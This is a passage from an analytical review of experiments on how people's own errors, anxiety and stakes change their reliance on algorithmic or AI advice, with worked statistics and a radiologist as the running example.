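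The reported effects are large. In the experiment with the climbing film, 90% of the anxious participants asked for advice, compared with 72% of those who watched fish. Among those who asked, the anxious participants gave the advice a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.39. In another experiment, participants listened to either the theme from *Psycho* or Handel's *Water Music* while they worked on a maths problem that almost nobody could solve in the time allowed. They were given a note, supposedly from an earlier participant, saying which answer to choose. In the anxious group, 68% chose it, compared with 41% in the other group.

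Three of the experiments on good and bad advice gave these averages, all from tasks about the value of coins in a jar:

| What the researchers varied | Neutral participants | Anxious participants |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was reasonable, or much too high (rated from 1 to 7 for quality) | 5.4 and 3.9 | 5.6 and 5.3 |
| Adviser had supposedly been accurate 80% of the time, or 50% (weight on advice) | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.56 and 0.60 |
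| Adviser was paid for the participant's accuracy, or for high estimates (weight on advice) | 0.34 and 0.15 | 0.58 and 0.61 |

In all three experiments, neutral participants discounted the worse adviser or the worse advice, and anxious participants hardly did so. But none of the experiments measured discernment as defined earlier. In the first, participants only rated the advice. In the other two, the advice was equally good in both conditions and only the description of the adviser changed.

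A fourth experiment, with 189 students, came closer. It gave them either reasonable or clearly unreasonable advice and measured how much they used. Neutral participants again discounted the unreasonable advice and anxious ones did not. However, the test of whether the two groups differed in this gave a p-value of 0.08, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%. So the evidence on discernment would be weaker than the paper's summary suggests even if the data were beyond question.

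The paper's explanation also favours the confidence account, although it seems to support a different theory. Anxious people did worse on a test of attention, in which they had to name the colour of printed words, but their self-confidence predicted how much advice they took and their test scores did not. These results suggest that anxiety raises reliance because people doubt their own judgment, not because worry leaves them too distracted to think.

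*After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (Byrne, 2025) reports that Gino denies committing any academic misconduct. On Many Co-Authors, Brooks says that she once had access to the raw data for the experiment about advisers with different records, but no longer does. Neither she nor Schweitzer reports ever having had the raw data for the other experiments, though Brooks is unsure about two of them. The project does not vet the answers it posts. No independent team appears to have published a replication, and without one the paper is a reason to investigate the effect of anxiety, not evidence of its size.

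Anxiety might also affect reliance on advice differently when the adviser is a machine. *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* starts from the idea that anxious people want emotional support as well as information, and that a kind adviser can provide that support. If so, an anxious radiologist might turn to a colleague before her software, and might not rely on the software any more than usual.

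The effects of other emotions are no better established. In two experiments, Gino and Schweitzer (2008), *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, found that grateful people took more advice than people in a neutral mood, and angry people took less. Taking more advice made people's judgments more accurate. The paper shares an author with the anxiety experiments, and its results warrant the same caution. Leon and colleagues tried to induce the same two emotions but failed, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts these results.

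Guilt and shame are probably closer than anxiety to what people feel after harming someone, and they may affect advice-taking differently. Anger and anxiety are both unpleasant, yet in these experiments they changed advice-taking in opposite directions. The 2012 paper attributes this to anger making people feel certain and anxiety making them feel uncertain. Guilt over a misread scan would presumably make the radiologist less certain, so she would rely more on the tool. But shame could make her want to prove that she can read scans without it. Acute stress seems to make people fall back on habit, which could either increase or decrease their reliance.

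### Raising the stakes

Fear of another mistake is easier to study than guilt, because researchers can raise the stakes of the next decision. Johnson (2026) did this with AI advice in *Raising the Stakes*. Participants looked at 40 invented X-rays of creatures made of blocks and decided whether each creature had a disease. They first did this alone, and later saw the same images with an AI's diagnosis, which was right for 28 of the 40.

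For 24 participants, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus depended on their accuracy. The other 28 read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and they could lose a £4.50 bonus if they got more than 10% of cases wrong. Everyone in fact received the full £4.50. Johnson expected higher stakes to make people more accurate and less likely to follow wrong advice.

The raised-stakes group took longer to make decisions with the AI but were no more accurate. They also gave more wrong answers on the cases that the AI got wrong, a small to medium difference (r = 0.27). Johnson counts this as over-reliance, but the measure includes cases in which the person had already made the same mistake alone, so the advice may not have affected some of those answers.

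When Johnson looked only at cases in which the person and the AI had first disagreed, the differences were trends at most:

| Median participant | Low stakes | Raised stakes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 61% | 67% | 0.51 |
| Own right answer kept against wrong advice | 42% | 33% | 0.054 |

The typical person therefore accepted 61% of right advice and 58% of wrong advice under low stakes, and 67% of each under raised stakes. By the formulas given earlier, d′ is roughly 0.08 in the first group and zero in the second, so neither group could tell right advice from wrong to any useful degree. Raised stakes may have made people somewhat more willing to accept advice of either kind, but with 52 participants this is uncertain.

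It is also unclear how strongly the participants felt the difference in stakes, because both groups gave the importance of the task a median rating of 5 out of 5. They may have feared losing money, but none had just made a costly mistake, so the experiment concerns the worry that might follow a serious error and not the error itself.

Its most interesting result concerns time. Under low stakes, people who took longer over a case were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in decision time, which is a typical amount of variation, multiplied the odds by about 3.1. They were also more likely to reject right advice, so taking longer seems to have made them more attached to their own view in general. Under raised stakes, the corresponding figure for keeping a right answer was

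3.1 × 0.32 ≈ 1.0

which means that extra time made no difference. Johnson describes people under raised stakes as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they thought. The estimates support a more modest conclusion, that the benefit of thinking longer disappeared. If that holds for specialists, a hospital that responds to a missed cancer by giving the radiologist more time with each flag may not make her any better at spotting the wrong ones.

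## Experiments that compare one's own mistakes with the machine's

A few experiments show people their own mistakes and then offer them machine advice. Studies of post-error slowing don't include the advice. Most of the researchers who ran the advice experiments wanted to know how people react to the machine's errors, so they say less about how people react to their own, although those are the results that apply to the radiologist.

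### Seeing one's own forecasts fail

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, in which people chose between a human's forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates, from 0 to 100. The model used the same facts.

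The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups, which differed in what they saw before the choice:

- 90 people made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each one how the student had really done.
- 90 people saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results.
- 90 people made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well.
- 91 people skipped the practice.

Everyone then moved on to ten more students, with a $1 bonus for each forecast within 5 points of the truth. Before seeing any of these students, participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

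The participants were poor forecasters. In the practice stage, those who could compare themselves with the model missed by an average of 27 points, compared with 23 for the model. Someone who answered 50 for every student would have missed by about 25, assuming the students' ranks were evenly spread. The bonuses suggest that about 14% of people's forecasts and 18% of the model's came within 5 points.

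People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. In two other studies, 1,446 online workers ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but people who had seen its forecasts were again less likely to choose it. In the smaller study, this effect was no longer significant when the researchers included only people who had seen the model outperform them. A study of 354 people who chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's also found the effect.

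The more relevant comparison for the radiologist is between people who saw only their own forecasts and people who saw nothing, because who learned about their own mistakes was determined at random. Seeing those mistakes did not make people significantly more likely to choose the model. The table gives average answers from the first study.

| | Saw no forecasts | Saw own only | Saw model's only | Saw both |
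|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own forecasts (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Confidence in the model's forecasts (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Own forecasts expected within 5 points | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Model's forecasts expected within 5 points | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% |

Seeing their own forecasts did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, in this study or in either airline study. In the study with a stranger's forecasts, seeing them did lower confidence in the stranger. This is thin evidence that people are more lenient towards themselves, because the two drops in confidence were nearly the same size. Compared with the group that saw nothing, confidence in the group that saw only the human's forecasts was 0.23 points lower when the forecasts were people's own and 0.32 points lower when they were a stranger's.

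A more exact question produced a different result: people who had seen only their own forecasts expected 27% of their forecasts to come within 5 points, compared with 37% among people who had seen nothing. The two groups expected about the same of the model, so people who had seen their own forecasts expected it to beat them by about 20 percentage points instead of 10. The theory that people compare trust with self-confidence predicts that many of them would switch to the model, but they did not. With about 90 people in each group, the first study could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points, but the larger airline study, with 1,036 participants, found no significant shift either.

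One possible reason people stuck with their own judgment is that a mistake can suggest that the task is hard as well as that the forecaster is poor. In the larger airline study, people without practice expected to rank 17 of the 50 states exactly right themselves, while people who had seen their own errors expected to get 8. But people who had seen only the model's errors also expected to get just 9 themselves, and people who had seen only their own errors expected the model to get 25 instead of 30. The true figures were about 2 for people and 6 for the model. A radiologist who has missed a cancer may likewise conclude that such cancers are hard for any person or tool to see, which gives her no reason to defer to the tool.

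People also rated themselves well above the model at learning from mistakes, and someone who expects to learn from an error has a reason not to count it fully against their next forecast. Most people who were equally confident in themselves and the model chose themselves. If that holds elsewhere, an error has to push people's confidence in themselves clearly below their confidence in the machine before it changes what they do.

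One result from the same paper favours the confidence account. In the second study, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, but some earned money for each forecast within 20 points of the truth, a far easier target than 5 points. They were more confident in their own forecasts than everyone else (3.20 against 2.67), but no more confident in the model's, and they chose the model less often. In a statistical analysis, self-confidence accounted for the difference in choices. People who could count more of their forecasts as successes were therefore more inclined to keep their own judgment, but they also knew the rule before they started and may simply have thought the task easy.

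These studies have two weaknesses as evidence about reliance. The researchers asked about confidence only after people had made their choice, so some answers may be justifications of it. People also made a single decision to hand over all the forecasts or none, whereas the radiologist decides flag by flag and may defer on some scans but not others. An all-or-nothing choice cannot show whether people defer selectively, or how well they tell good advice from bad.

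### Bad advice from a computer and from a person

In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people saw the model's forecasts alongside the actual outcomes before acting on any of the forecasts. Following bad advice is a different experience because the person shares in the error.

*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found that after an adviser made a mistake, people reduced their use of its advice more if it was a computer than if it was a human. It did not find that people generally used the human's advice more. The news site Quartz, describing the experiment before its publication, reported that 160 undergraduates made 14 forecasts about the scheduling of hospital operating rooms, with help from either an "advanced computer system" or a specialist, and received faulty advice halfway through. Use of the computer's advice then fell from 70% to less than 45%, while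 use of the specialist's fell by only about 5%.

Self-protection does not fully explain this, because students who wanted to avoid blaming themselves could have blamed the specialist as easily as the computer. They seem to have held the computer to a higher standard or felt less goodwill towards it. They did report having more in common with the human adviser. In the dissertation *Mortal Versus Machine*, which includes this experiment and two others, Prahl (2018) also found that people judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice, especially when the machine had replaced a human.

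A later experiment did not find the same immediate reaction. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) asked people in Britain to forecast a river's level and decide how high to stack sandbags. They analysed 87 participants over ten rounds. Half got advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, and half got the same numbers labelled as coming from an expert. The first round's advice was very bad and cost anyone who followed it 30% of their starting money, but all the later advice was good.

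After the bad advice, the weight people gave to the algorithm did not fall further than the weight they gave to the expert. The estimated difference was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.137, so the data are compatible with a true difference from about −0.26 to 0.28. Because the average weight on advice was only 0.36, that range is too wide to rule out a large extra aversion to the algorithm, and a larger experiment would be needed to do so. By the last round, the weight on the algorithm's advice had risen by roughly 0.3 more than the weight on the expert's, a difference that was only just significant.

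The two experiments also differ in ways that could explain their results. In the sandbag task, the adviser failed at the start, before anyone depended on it, and the screen always showed its average error over the previous 34 periods. People who can see a long record have a reason to treat one failure as an exception. In the hospital task, the adviser failed after seven rounds of good advice. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites another experiment, on financial forecasting, in which reliance on an algorithm fell faster than reliance on a human after errors. On balance, bad advice probably reduces people's reliance on a machine more than their reliance on a person, at least for a while. A radiologist who missed a cancer because the tool had marked the scan as clear would then rely on the tool less, whatever she thought of her own part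 in the mistake.

### Overriding advice and losing

Gill and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when someone overrides a machine and turns out to be wrong. In their main experiment, 88 people played 50 rounds of rock, paper, scissors with advice from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. The opponents were human and had no such help. In each round, a player made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's suggestion, and then kept the choice or switched.

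The advice was only slightly useful. A player who always took it would have won 35.2% of rounds instead of 30.8%, and lost 30.6% instead of 35.3%. Players rejected it about half the time when it contradicted their first choice. The table shows how often they rejected such advice, depending on what they did in the previous round and how that round ended.

| In the previous round, the player had | Rejected advice after a win | After a draw | After a loss |
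|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 15.5% | 27.5% | 37.1% |
| Rejected the advice | 79.0% | 79.4% | 58.0% |

Much of the difference between the two rows comes from habit, since some players rejected advice far more often than others throughout. The differences within a row show the effect of winning or losing. Players who had rejected the advice and lost were 21 percentage points less likely to reject it again than players who had rejected it and won. Their own error therefore made them more willing to follow the machine, as both the confidence account and the rule of switching after a loss predict. However, most players who had rejected the advice and lost still rejected the next piece of advice.

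Gill and colleagues also fitted a model that compares each player only with themselves. They estimated that losing after rejecting the advice, compared with winning, roughly halved the odds of rejecting it the next time. Losing after following the advice roughly tripled those odds. Players therefore reacted to both kinds of error, but more strongly when they had followed the machine. They also treated a draw as a success if they had rejected the advice, even though following it would have won some of those rounds.

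Players who rejected contradicting advice and lost could always see that the advice would have done better. If a player kept rock and lost, for example, the opponent had played paper, so the algorithm must have suggested either paper, which would have drawn, or scissors, which would have won. Compared with after a win, the odds of rejecting the next advice were about a third lower when the rejected advice would have drawn and more than half lower when it would have won. A radiologist who dismissed a correct flag is like the player whose rejected advice would have won. A radiologist who missed a cancer without any tool has no evidence that a tool would have found it, so this experiment gives less reason to expect her to rely more on machine advice.

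Over the longer run, the players' own errors made no visible difference. The researchers counted how many of each player's first choices would have lost in the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 rounds, and compared this with how often the player later rejected advice that contradicted their choice. The correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.03 to 0.06. Players who had done badly in the 50 rounds they had played against people without advice also did not rely more on the algorithm. The algorithm's record did matter, as players who had seen more winning advice early on rejected less advice later, and those who had seen more losing advice over the first 15 rounds or more tended to reject more.

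A reaction in the next round and no effect over the following rounds can both be real, because the reaction may fade quickly. The published rates allow a rough estimate of how quickly. After rejecting contradicting advice, players rejected it again 71.9% of the time, and after following it they rejected it 26.0% of the time. If only the last decision matters, the share of any change that survives into the next round is

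0.719 − 0.260 ≈ 0.46

If 0.46 of the effect carries over from each round to the next, a loss that lowers the chance of rejecting advice by 21 percentage points in the following round would lower it by about 10, 4, 2 and 1 points in the four rounds after that. One such loss would prevent about 0.4 rejections in total. This would lower the average rejection rate over 45 rounds by less than one percentage point, far too little to detect with 88 players. The effect probably fades even faster, because part of the 0.46 reflects the players' fixed habits.

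The two analyses also measure a player's own errors differently. The long-run count includes every first choice that would have lost, even if the player then took the advice and won, so some of the errors it counts did the player no harm. With so few players, a modest lasting effect might not show up in the correlations.

Players were more likely to reject the algorithm's advice in the round after they had followed it and lost, which is hard to justify as learning. The algorithm improved a player's chances of winning by less than five percentage points, so one lost round is very little evidence about whether to trust it. When the same people played against a copy of the algorithm, they rejected advice more often overall, but a loss after following it no longer made them more likely to reject it in the next round.

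The radiologist, unlike the player, may not be back to normal after five scans. In the game, a new result arrived within seconds and gave the player something else to react to. The radiologist may not learn for a year whether she read the next scans correctly, so until then she has no new success or failure to react to instead of the missed cancer. Because every decision in rock, paper, scissors comes with a result, the game can't show whether such a reaction fades with each new decision or only with each new result.

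### Taking the blame for a poor AI

Players in that game became warier of the algorithm after they followed it and lost. Participants in Chong and colleagues' experiment responded in nearly the opposite way, blaming themselves when a poor AI failed.

In a chess experiment described in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), 100 participants looked for the best next move in three practice puzzles and 30 further ones. They chose a move of their own before using the AI's help. The quality of the AI changed at the 20th puzzle, in opposite directions for two groups (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence*). The researchers combined the results with a mathematical model of how good and bad experiences change people's confidence in the AI and in themselves.

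Chong and colleagues call the result a vicious cycle. Someone takes a bad suggestion, gets the puzzle wrong and concludes that they are bad at chess. Their lower self-confidence makes them more likely to accept the next suggestion, which may also be bad. According to Gill and colleagues' account of the study, inaccurate advice also lowered people's confidence in the AI, but this did little to protect them because whether they accepted its moves depended on their confidence in themselves.

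It is not clear why chess players blamed themselves when the students in the hospital task blamed the computer. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, so people may assume that a wrong answer in chess is their own fault. A person who plays a bad move the computer suggested has also had the chance to check it and missed the problem. The radiologist is in a similar position when she agrees with a tool that misses a cancer. If she believes the tool is generally better than she is, she may blame herself for the miss and check less carefully the next time it marks a scan as clear.

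This evidence is mainly about joint errors. It supports the idea that lower self-confidence raises reliance, but it doesn't show what happens after people override good advice and fail. The data could help answer that, because they record the AI's help, the feedback, and the participants' confidence and decisions for every puzzle. A researcher could take each case in which someone rejected a correct move and got the puzzle wrong, and see how they responded to the next suggestion.

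### How strongly self-confidence predicts acceptance

Newer experiments measure the link between self-confidence and acceptance more directly, one decision at a time. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 master's students solved puzzles that required finding the missing panel of a visual pattern. They gave an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, students with the lowest confidence adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of adoption by about 42%.

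This relationship is much stronger than the tiny one in the pathology study described earlier. It also held after Cohen and colleagues accounted for whether the student's answer and the AI's were correct. So confidence seems to have affected students' readiness to accept any advice, beyond its value as a sign of who was right. Their confidence was a poor sign of that, since they got only 37% of the puzzles right on their own but rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 on average.

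The analysis covers 206 disagreements, and the researchers call it exploratory. It also compares puzzles and people with different levels of confidence, so it does not test what happens when one person's confidence drops. A student who felt unsure about an odd pattern had a reason to defer on that puzzle, but a radiologist shaken by a missed cancer may feel unsure about every scan, including those she reads well. She may not respond the same way.

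Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 121 online workers read short summaries of companies' conference calls and predict whether the share price would rise or fall. The workers then saw an AI's prediction, along with a randomly chosen statement that the AI was either 51% or 80% accurate. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its prediction this often:

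| Self-confidence before the advice | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 45% |

Unconfident people accepted more advice and paid less attention to its stated quality. They accepted advice from an AI described as little better than a coin toss almost as often as advice from one described as good. If losing confidence after an error has the same effect, the radiologist would accept more flags and become worse at judging which tools or flags to trust. The anxiety experiments by Gino and her co-authors reported a similar pattern, but other researchers cannot check their data. The evidence here is also uncertain, because Takayanagi and colleagues recorded prediction and confidence on a single scale, from −100 for a certain fall to 100 for a certain rise. When the AI predicts a fall, a person who moves 20 points towards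 it, from 5 to −15, counts as having accepted its prediction, but a person who moves from 80 to 60 counts as having rejected it. Some of the difference between confident and unconfident people may therefore come from the scale.

The paper claims that shaping people's confidence could improve the joint results of people and AI by nearly 50%. That estimate assumes perfect control over confidence. It compares the acceptance rates of people who already felt confident or unconfident, and assumes that someone moved from one state to the other would behave like those already there. The researchers varied the tone of the summaries, and tone was related to confidence, which suggests that small changes in wording might shift confidence. Whether this would change reliance as predicted is still untested.

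Together, these studies make it fairly likely that people who doubt themselves accept more machine advice. The evidence that errors cause self-doubt is weaker. In the forecasting studies, 10 or 15 rounds of feedback on large errors did not reliably lower people's general confidence in themselves. Their more exact estimates did drop, but this did not change their choices.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

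In the experiments described so far, people had only one adviser, and any feedback on a decision came quickly. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, made it harder to tell what had gone wrong. Their analysis covered 26people, who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. In each round, players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's, making a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. One AI advised them on defence and another on attack. The final score appeared at the end of the round and did not show which decisions had caused it.

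The timing of the defence affected the score more than the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent aircraft to defend late and a few at a time, but the defence AI recommended sending them early and together. Yet after a bad game, players often abandoned the attack AI's less harmful advice to attack early and switched to attacking late, even when they left their defence unchanged.

Parakh and Feigh inferred misplaced blame from players' changes in strategy, without analysing the questionnaires in which players rated their trust in each AI. The players may have had a sensible reason for those changes, such as keeping aircraft in reserve after a heavy loss. Parakh and Feigh also defined the best strategy as the one that had scored highest in these games. Once players departed from the advice, the game and the later recommendations changed too, which makes it harder to say which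 advice they should have rejected.

The size of the loss seems to have mattered too. Players became more defensive after very bad games than after very good ones, but their play did not differ reliably between mildly bad and mildly good games. This result comes from 26 players and has a p-value of 0.043, so it is only weak evidence that the severity of an error affects what people do next. It also conflicts with Forder and Dyson's finding that bigger losses in rock, paper, scissors did not make people switch more.

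The delay makes the game closer to the radiologist's work than the other experiments are. She learns about the missed cancer long after her decision, and the tool, a colleague who read the same scan, the image quality and her own haste could all have contributed to the error. She could easily correct for the wrong cause, for instance by accepting more of the tool's flags when the problem was that she had been reading too fast.

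### Small stakes, quick feedback and no victim

None of these experiments included a serious error. In the first forecasting study, choosing one's own judgment over the model's cost about 40 cents on average. Players of rock, paper, scissors could lose 2 euros in a round, but only if it was one of the 12 rounds the researchers randomly picked for payment. Wrong forecasts hurt no one, and no participant had to explain one to a patient or an employer. The experiments therefore can't test the accounts based on blame and distress, and they provide little evidence about guilt.

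Small stakes might also hide an effect of confidence. People have little reason to question their abilities after misjudging Ohio's airline traffic, but someone who shrugs off that error might be badly shaken by missing a cancer. However, the participants were mostly new to their tasks. A novice should learn more about her skill from one error than an expert with thousands of cases behind her, yet these novices barely reacted to theirs. If the radiologist reacts more strongly, the cause is more likely to be the harm and its consequences than what she learns about her skill.

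When the experiments gave feedback, it usually came quickly and covered successes as well as failures. A forecaster who made a large error on one student might come close on the next and feel reassured. In screening, a radiologist is much more likely to hear about a cancer she missed than about the many healthy women she correctly sent home. One bad case can then affect her view of her own accuracy far more than it would if she saw her complete record.

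In these experiments, participants also don't suffer from their own mistakes. Gill and colleagues mention a study in which they did. Its participants, who were diabetes patients, relied more on an algorithm's advice after their own mistakes but not after the algorithm's mistakes.

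## Records of people using an algorithm in daily life

*Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* (Lin, Kim and Tong, 2026), a working paper, analyses 221,000 decisions by diabetes patients about how much insulin to take. It is probably the closest field test of how a person's own error changes their use of machine advice. A wrong dose could make the patients unwell within hours.

### How a calculator recommends a dose

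People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it, usually before each meal. If the dose is too small, their blood sugar stays high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. Taking too much can quickly make them shaky and confused, or in severe cases unconscious.

Many patients use a calculator built into their insulin pump. *ESCADA* (2021), a paper about a newer way of choosing doses, gives a typical formula:

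dose = carbohydrate / carbohydrate ratio + (current blood sugar − target) / correction factor

The carbohydrate ratio is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is how far one unit lowers blood sugar. If the answer is below zero, the recommended dose is zero. Suppose a man is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, and his ratio is 10. His blood sugar is 180 mg/dl, his target is 120 and his correction factor is 30. The calculator recommends

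60 / 10 + (180 − 120) / 30 = 6 + 2 = 8 units

The arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. The patient must estimate the carbohydrate in his meal. *ESCADA* notes that the ratio and the correction factor need precise tuning for each patient, and that even a well-tuned formula leaves out other factors that affect blood sugar after a meal. It cites research in which correction doses made up 9% of patients' daily insulin because the calculator had failed.

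When an insulin pump recommends a dose, the patient can take a different one. *LSTMs and Deep Residual Networks for Carbohydrate and Bolus Recommendations* (2021) compared the recommended and delivered doses in the records of one group of pump users and found that they often overrode the recommendation.

Overriding a recommended dose can be the right decision. DiabetesNet's *bolus calculator* page for patients reports diabetes specialist Irl Hirsch's suggestion that they may need to override as often as 25% of the time, because they have information that the pump doesn't have. For example, they may need to cut the recommended dose by as much as half around exercise.

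These records do not show what dose the patient would have chosen without the calculator, so if use increases, part of the increase could come from patients who have learned to estimate doses the way the calculator does.

### Deciding whose error it was

A blood-sugar reading a few hours later shows whether a dose worked. To decide whether the person or the calculator was wrong when a reading is bad, a researcher also has to use the correction factor to estimate what the dose not taken would have done. The table continues the invented example, in which the calculator recommends 8 units and each unit lowers blood sugar by 30. Readings from 70 to 180 are treated as acceptable.

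| Dose taken | Later reading | Estimated reading with 8 units | Whose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 60 | 120 | The patient's |
| 8 units | 250 | 250 | The calculator's, and the patient followed it |
| 10 units | 250 | 310 | Both, but the calculator's was larger |
| 6 units | 170 | 110 | Neither |

A cruder rule would count every bad reading after an override as the patient's error. It would misclassify the third case, because that patient's two extra units helped.

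Even the better rule can count the patient's mistake as the calculator's. Suppose he enters 40 grams for a meal that contains 60. The calculator recommends 6 units, he takes them, and his blood sugar ends up about 60 mg/dl too high. In the records this looks like bad advice that he followed, but the mistake was his. If he realises he miscounted, he has no reason to use the calculator less. Cases like this would make patients seem more forgiving of the calculator's errors than they are.

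### The two reactions compared

Lin and colleagues found that patients used the algorithm more after their own mistakes, and that this increase was larger than any decrease after the algorithm's mistakes. Their abstract does not give the size of either change. Gill and colleagues describe a result in the same direction from *What Drives Algorithm Use?* (Lin, Kim and Tong, 2022), which appears to be an earlier version of the paper.

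An imbalance like this would push patients towards the calculator over time, but not all the way. Let q be the share of recommendations that a patient follows. Overriding goes wrong with probability e, and each such error raises q by u. Following goes wrong with probability a, and each such error lowers q by v. The two effects cancel when

(1 − q) × e × u = q × a × v

If both choices go wrong equally often and u is twice v, q settles at two thirds. The patient then makes twice as many errors by following as by overriding, but each error from following has half the effect. If overriding goes wrong more often than following, q settles higher. This fits the paper's conclusion that feedback on performance may increase people's use of algorithms when they use them repeatedly.

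Following more recommendations is not always better. If Hirsch's figure is right for a given patient, 25 of every 100 recommended doses need changing. If a bad experience leads that patient to follow 90 of them, he will accept at least 15 doses that he should have changed.

### Why the laboratory result was different

The patients turned to the calculator after their own errors, which conflicts with Dietvorst and colleagues' argument that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in themselves. Participants in the Dietvorst research did not choose the model significantly more often after seeing their own errors.

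Lin and colleagues ran a controlled laboratory experiment to explain the conflict and observed both patterns. People's reactions favoured humans over the algorithm when they made a single decision, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found, but favoured the algorithm when they made repeated decisions.

Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the players of rock, paper, scissors also made repeated decisions, yet they reacted at least as strongly to losing after following the algorithm as after rejecting it. However, the advice in that game was barely useful, and most patients presumably have better reasons to trust a dose calculator.

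The length of each track record may matter more. A patient usually overrides the calculator for a particular reason, such as a belief that pizza needs more insulin than the formula allows. He may have tested that belief five times but followed the calculator hundreds of times. Since one error counts for more against a short track record than a long one, a rational patient would react more to a failed override than to a failed recommendation.

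Unlike the patients, the radiologist often has a longer record of her own performance than of the tool's. She may have read scans for 20 years but used the tool only since last spring. By the same reasoning, she would react more to the tool's errors than to her own, so the patients' behaviour may be a poor guide to hers.

Physical harm does not easily explain why patients reacted less to the calculator's errors than to their own. Patients feel their own mistakes physically, which makes them hard to ignore or explain away, but the calculator's errors feel just as bad. The pattern also appeared in the laboratory, so physical harm can't be necessary for it.

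Dietvorst and colleagues also asked for a single choice covering ten forecasts, from people with no history of using the model, whereas the insulin records contain many small choices by people who may already have had firm habits. A slight loss of self-confidence may not be enough to make someone hand over ten forecasts at once, but it could easily change the decision on one doubtful dose. Habits also affect the size of the change, because a patient who rarely uses the calculator can increase his use more than he can reduce it.

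### Could the pattern arise without any reaction to errors?

The most serious alternative explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual observation to be followed by a more typical one. A patient who follows 70% of the calculator's recommendations at random, and learns nothing from the results, would still seem to change his behavior after an error. If he erred by overriding the calculator, his use would seem to rise by 70 points, from 0% at the time of the error to his usual 70%. If he erred by following it, his use would seem to fall by 30 points, from 100% to 70%.

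This patient does not react to his own errors or to the calculator's. A researcher who only compared each decision with the next would still conclude that he reacts more than twice as strongly to his own. The same false difference would appear for any patient who follows more than half of the recommendations.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a patient's overrides that ended badly with the same patient's overrides that ended well, and by doing the same for the recommendations he followed. Gill and colleagues compared their players this way. The insulin records are evidence about reactions to error only to the extent that the imbalance persists in such a comparison.

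Difficult days could also create a false link between a patient's errors and his reliance on the pump, as fatigue could in the radiologist's case. A fever, for example, might make a patient both misjudge his doses and accept whatever the pump recommends. Exercise could create a false link in the opposite direction, because it makes blood sugar harder to predict and is also a time when patients are told to override the pump.

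Researchers could check when a patient's use of the calculator rises. If it rises before he has seen the bad reading, the reading can't be the cause. They could also compare calculator use after readings just below 70 with use after readings just above it. The days that produced a 69 and a 71 are probably much alike, but a patient who treats 70 as the limit will regard only the 69 as a mistake. The laboratory experiment also helps, because fevers and exercise don't explain why its participants behaved similarly.

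A bad blood sugar reading also changes the next decision. After taking too little insulin, a patient may need a dose just to bring his blood sugar down, with no meal to estimate. He may use the calculator more or less often for these correction doses than for meal doses, even when he has not made a recent error. A fair test would compare doses of the same type.

These objections do not disprove the finding. In the game, players who rejected advice and lost became more willing to accept it. Together with that result, the insulin study makes it likely that people rely more on a machine after wrongly overriding it, at least for a short time. The study provides much less evidence about errors people make without machine advice.

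### Harm to oneself, with no inquiry

A patient who takes the wrong dose harms himself. He does not have to explain the error to a family, and nobody investigates him, though a doctor may review his pump records at the next appointment. The increase in use is therefore unlikely to come from a wish to make the most defensible choice. People can evidently rely more on a machine after an error even when they have little reason to fear blame.

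The radiologist has harmed someone else and may face a complaint. Guilt and fear of blame could strengthen or reverse the effect seen in patients, and the insulin records can't show which.

Most dosing errors are also minor. Someone who takes insulin five times a day makes more than 1,800 dosing decisions a year, and high readings are a routine part of the illness. A blood sugar low that leaves a patient unconscious is closer in seriousness to a missed cancer. Researchers with enough such cases could test whether use of the calculator changes more after a dangerous low than after a slightly high reading. A larger change would suggest that people respond to the harm as well as to what the error shows about their skill.

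### Shops, investments and public services

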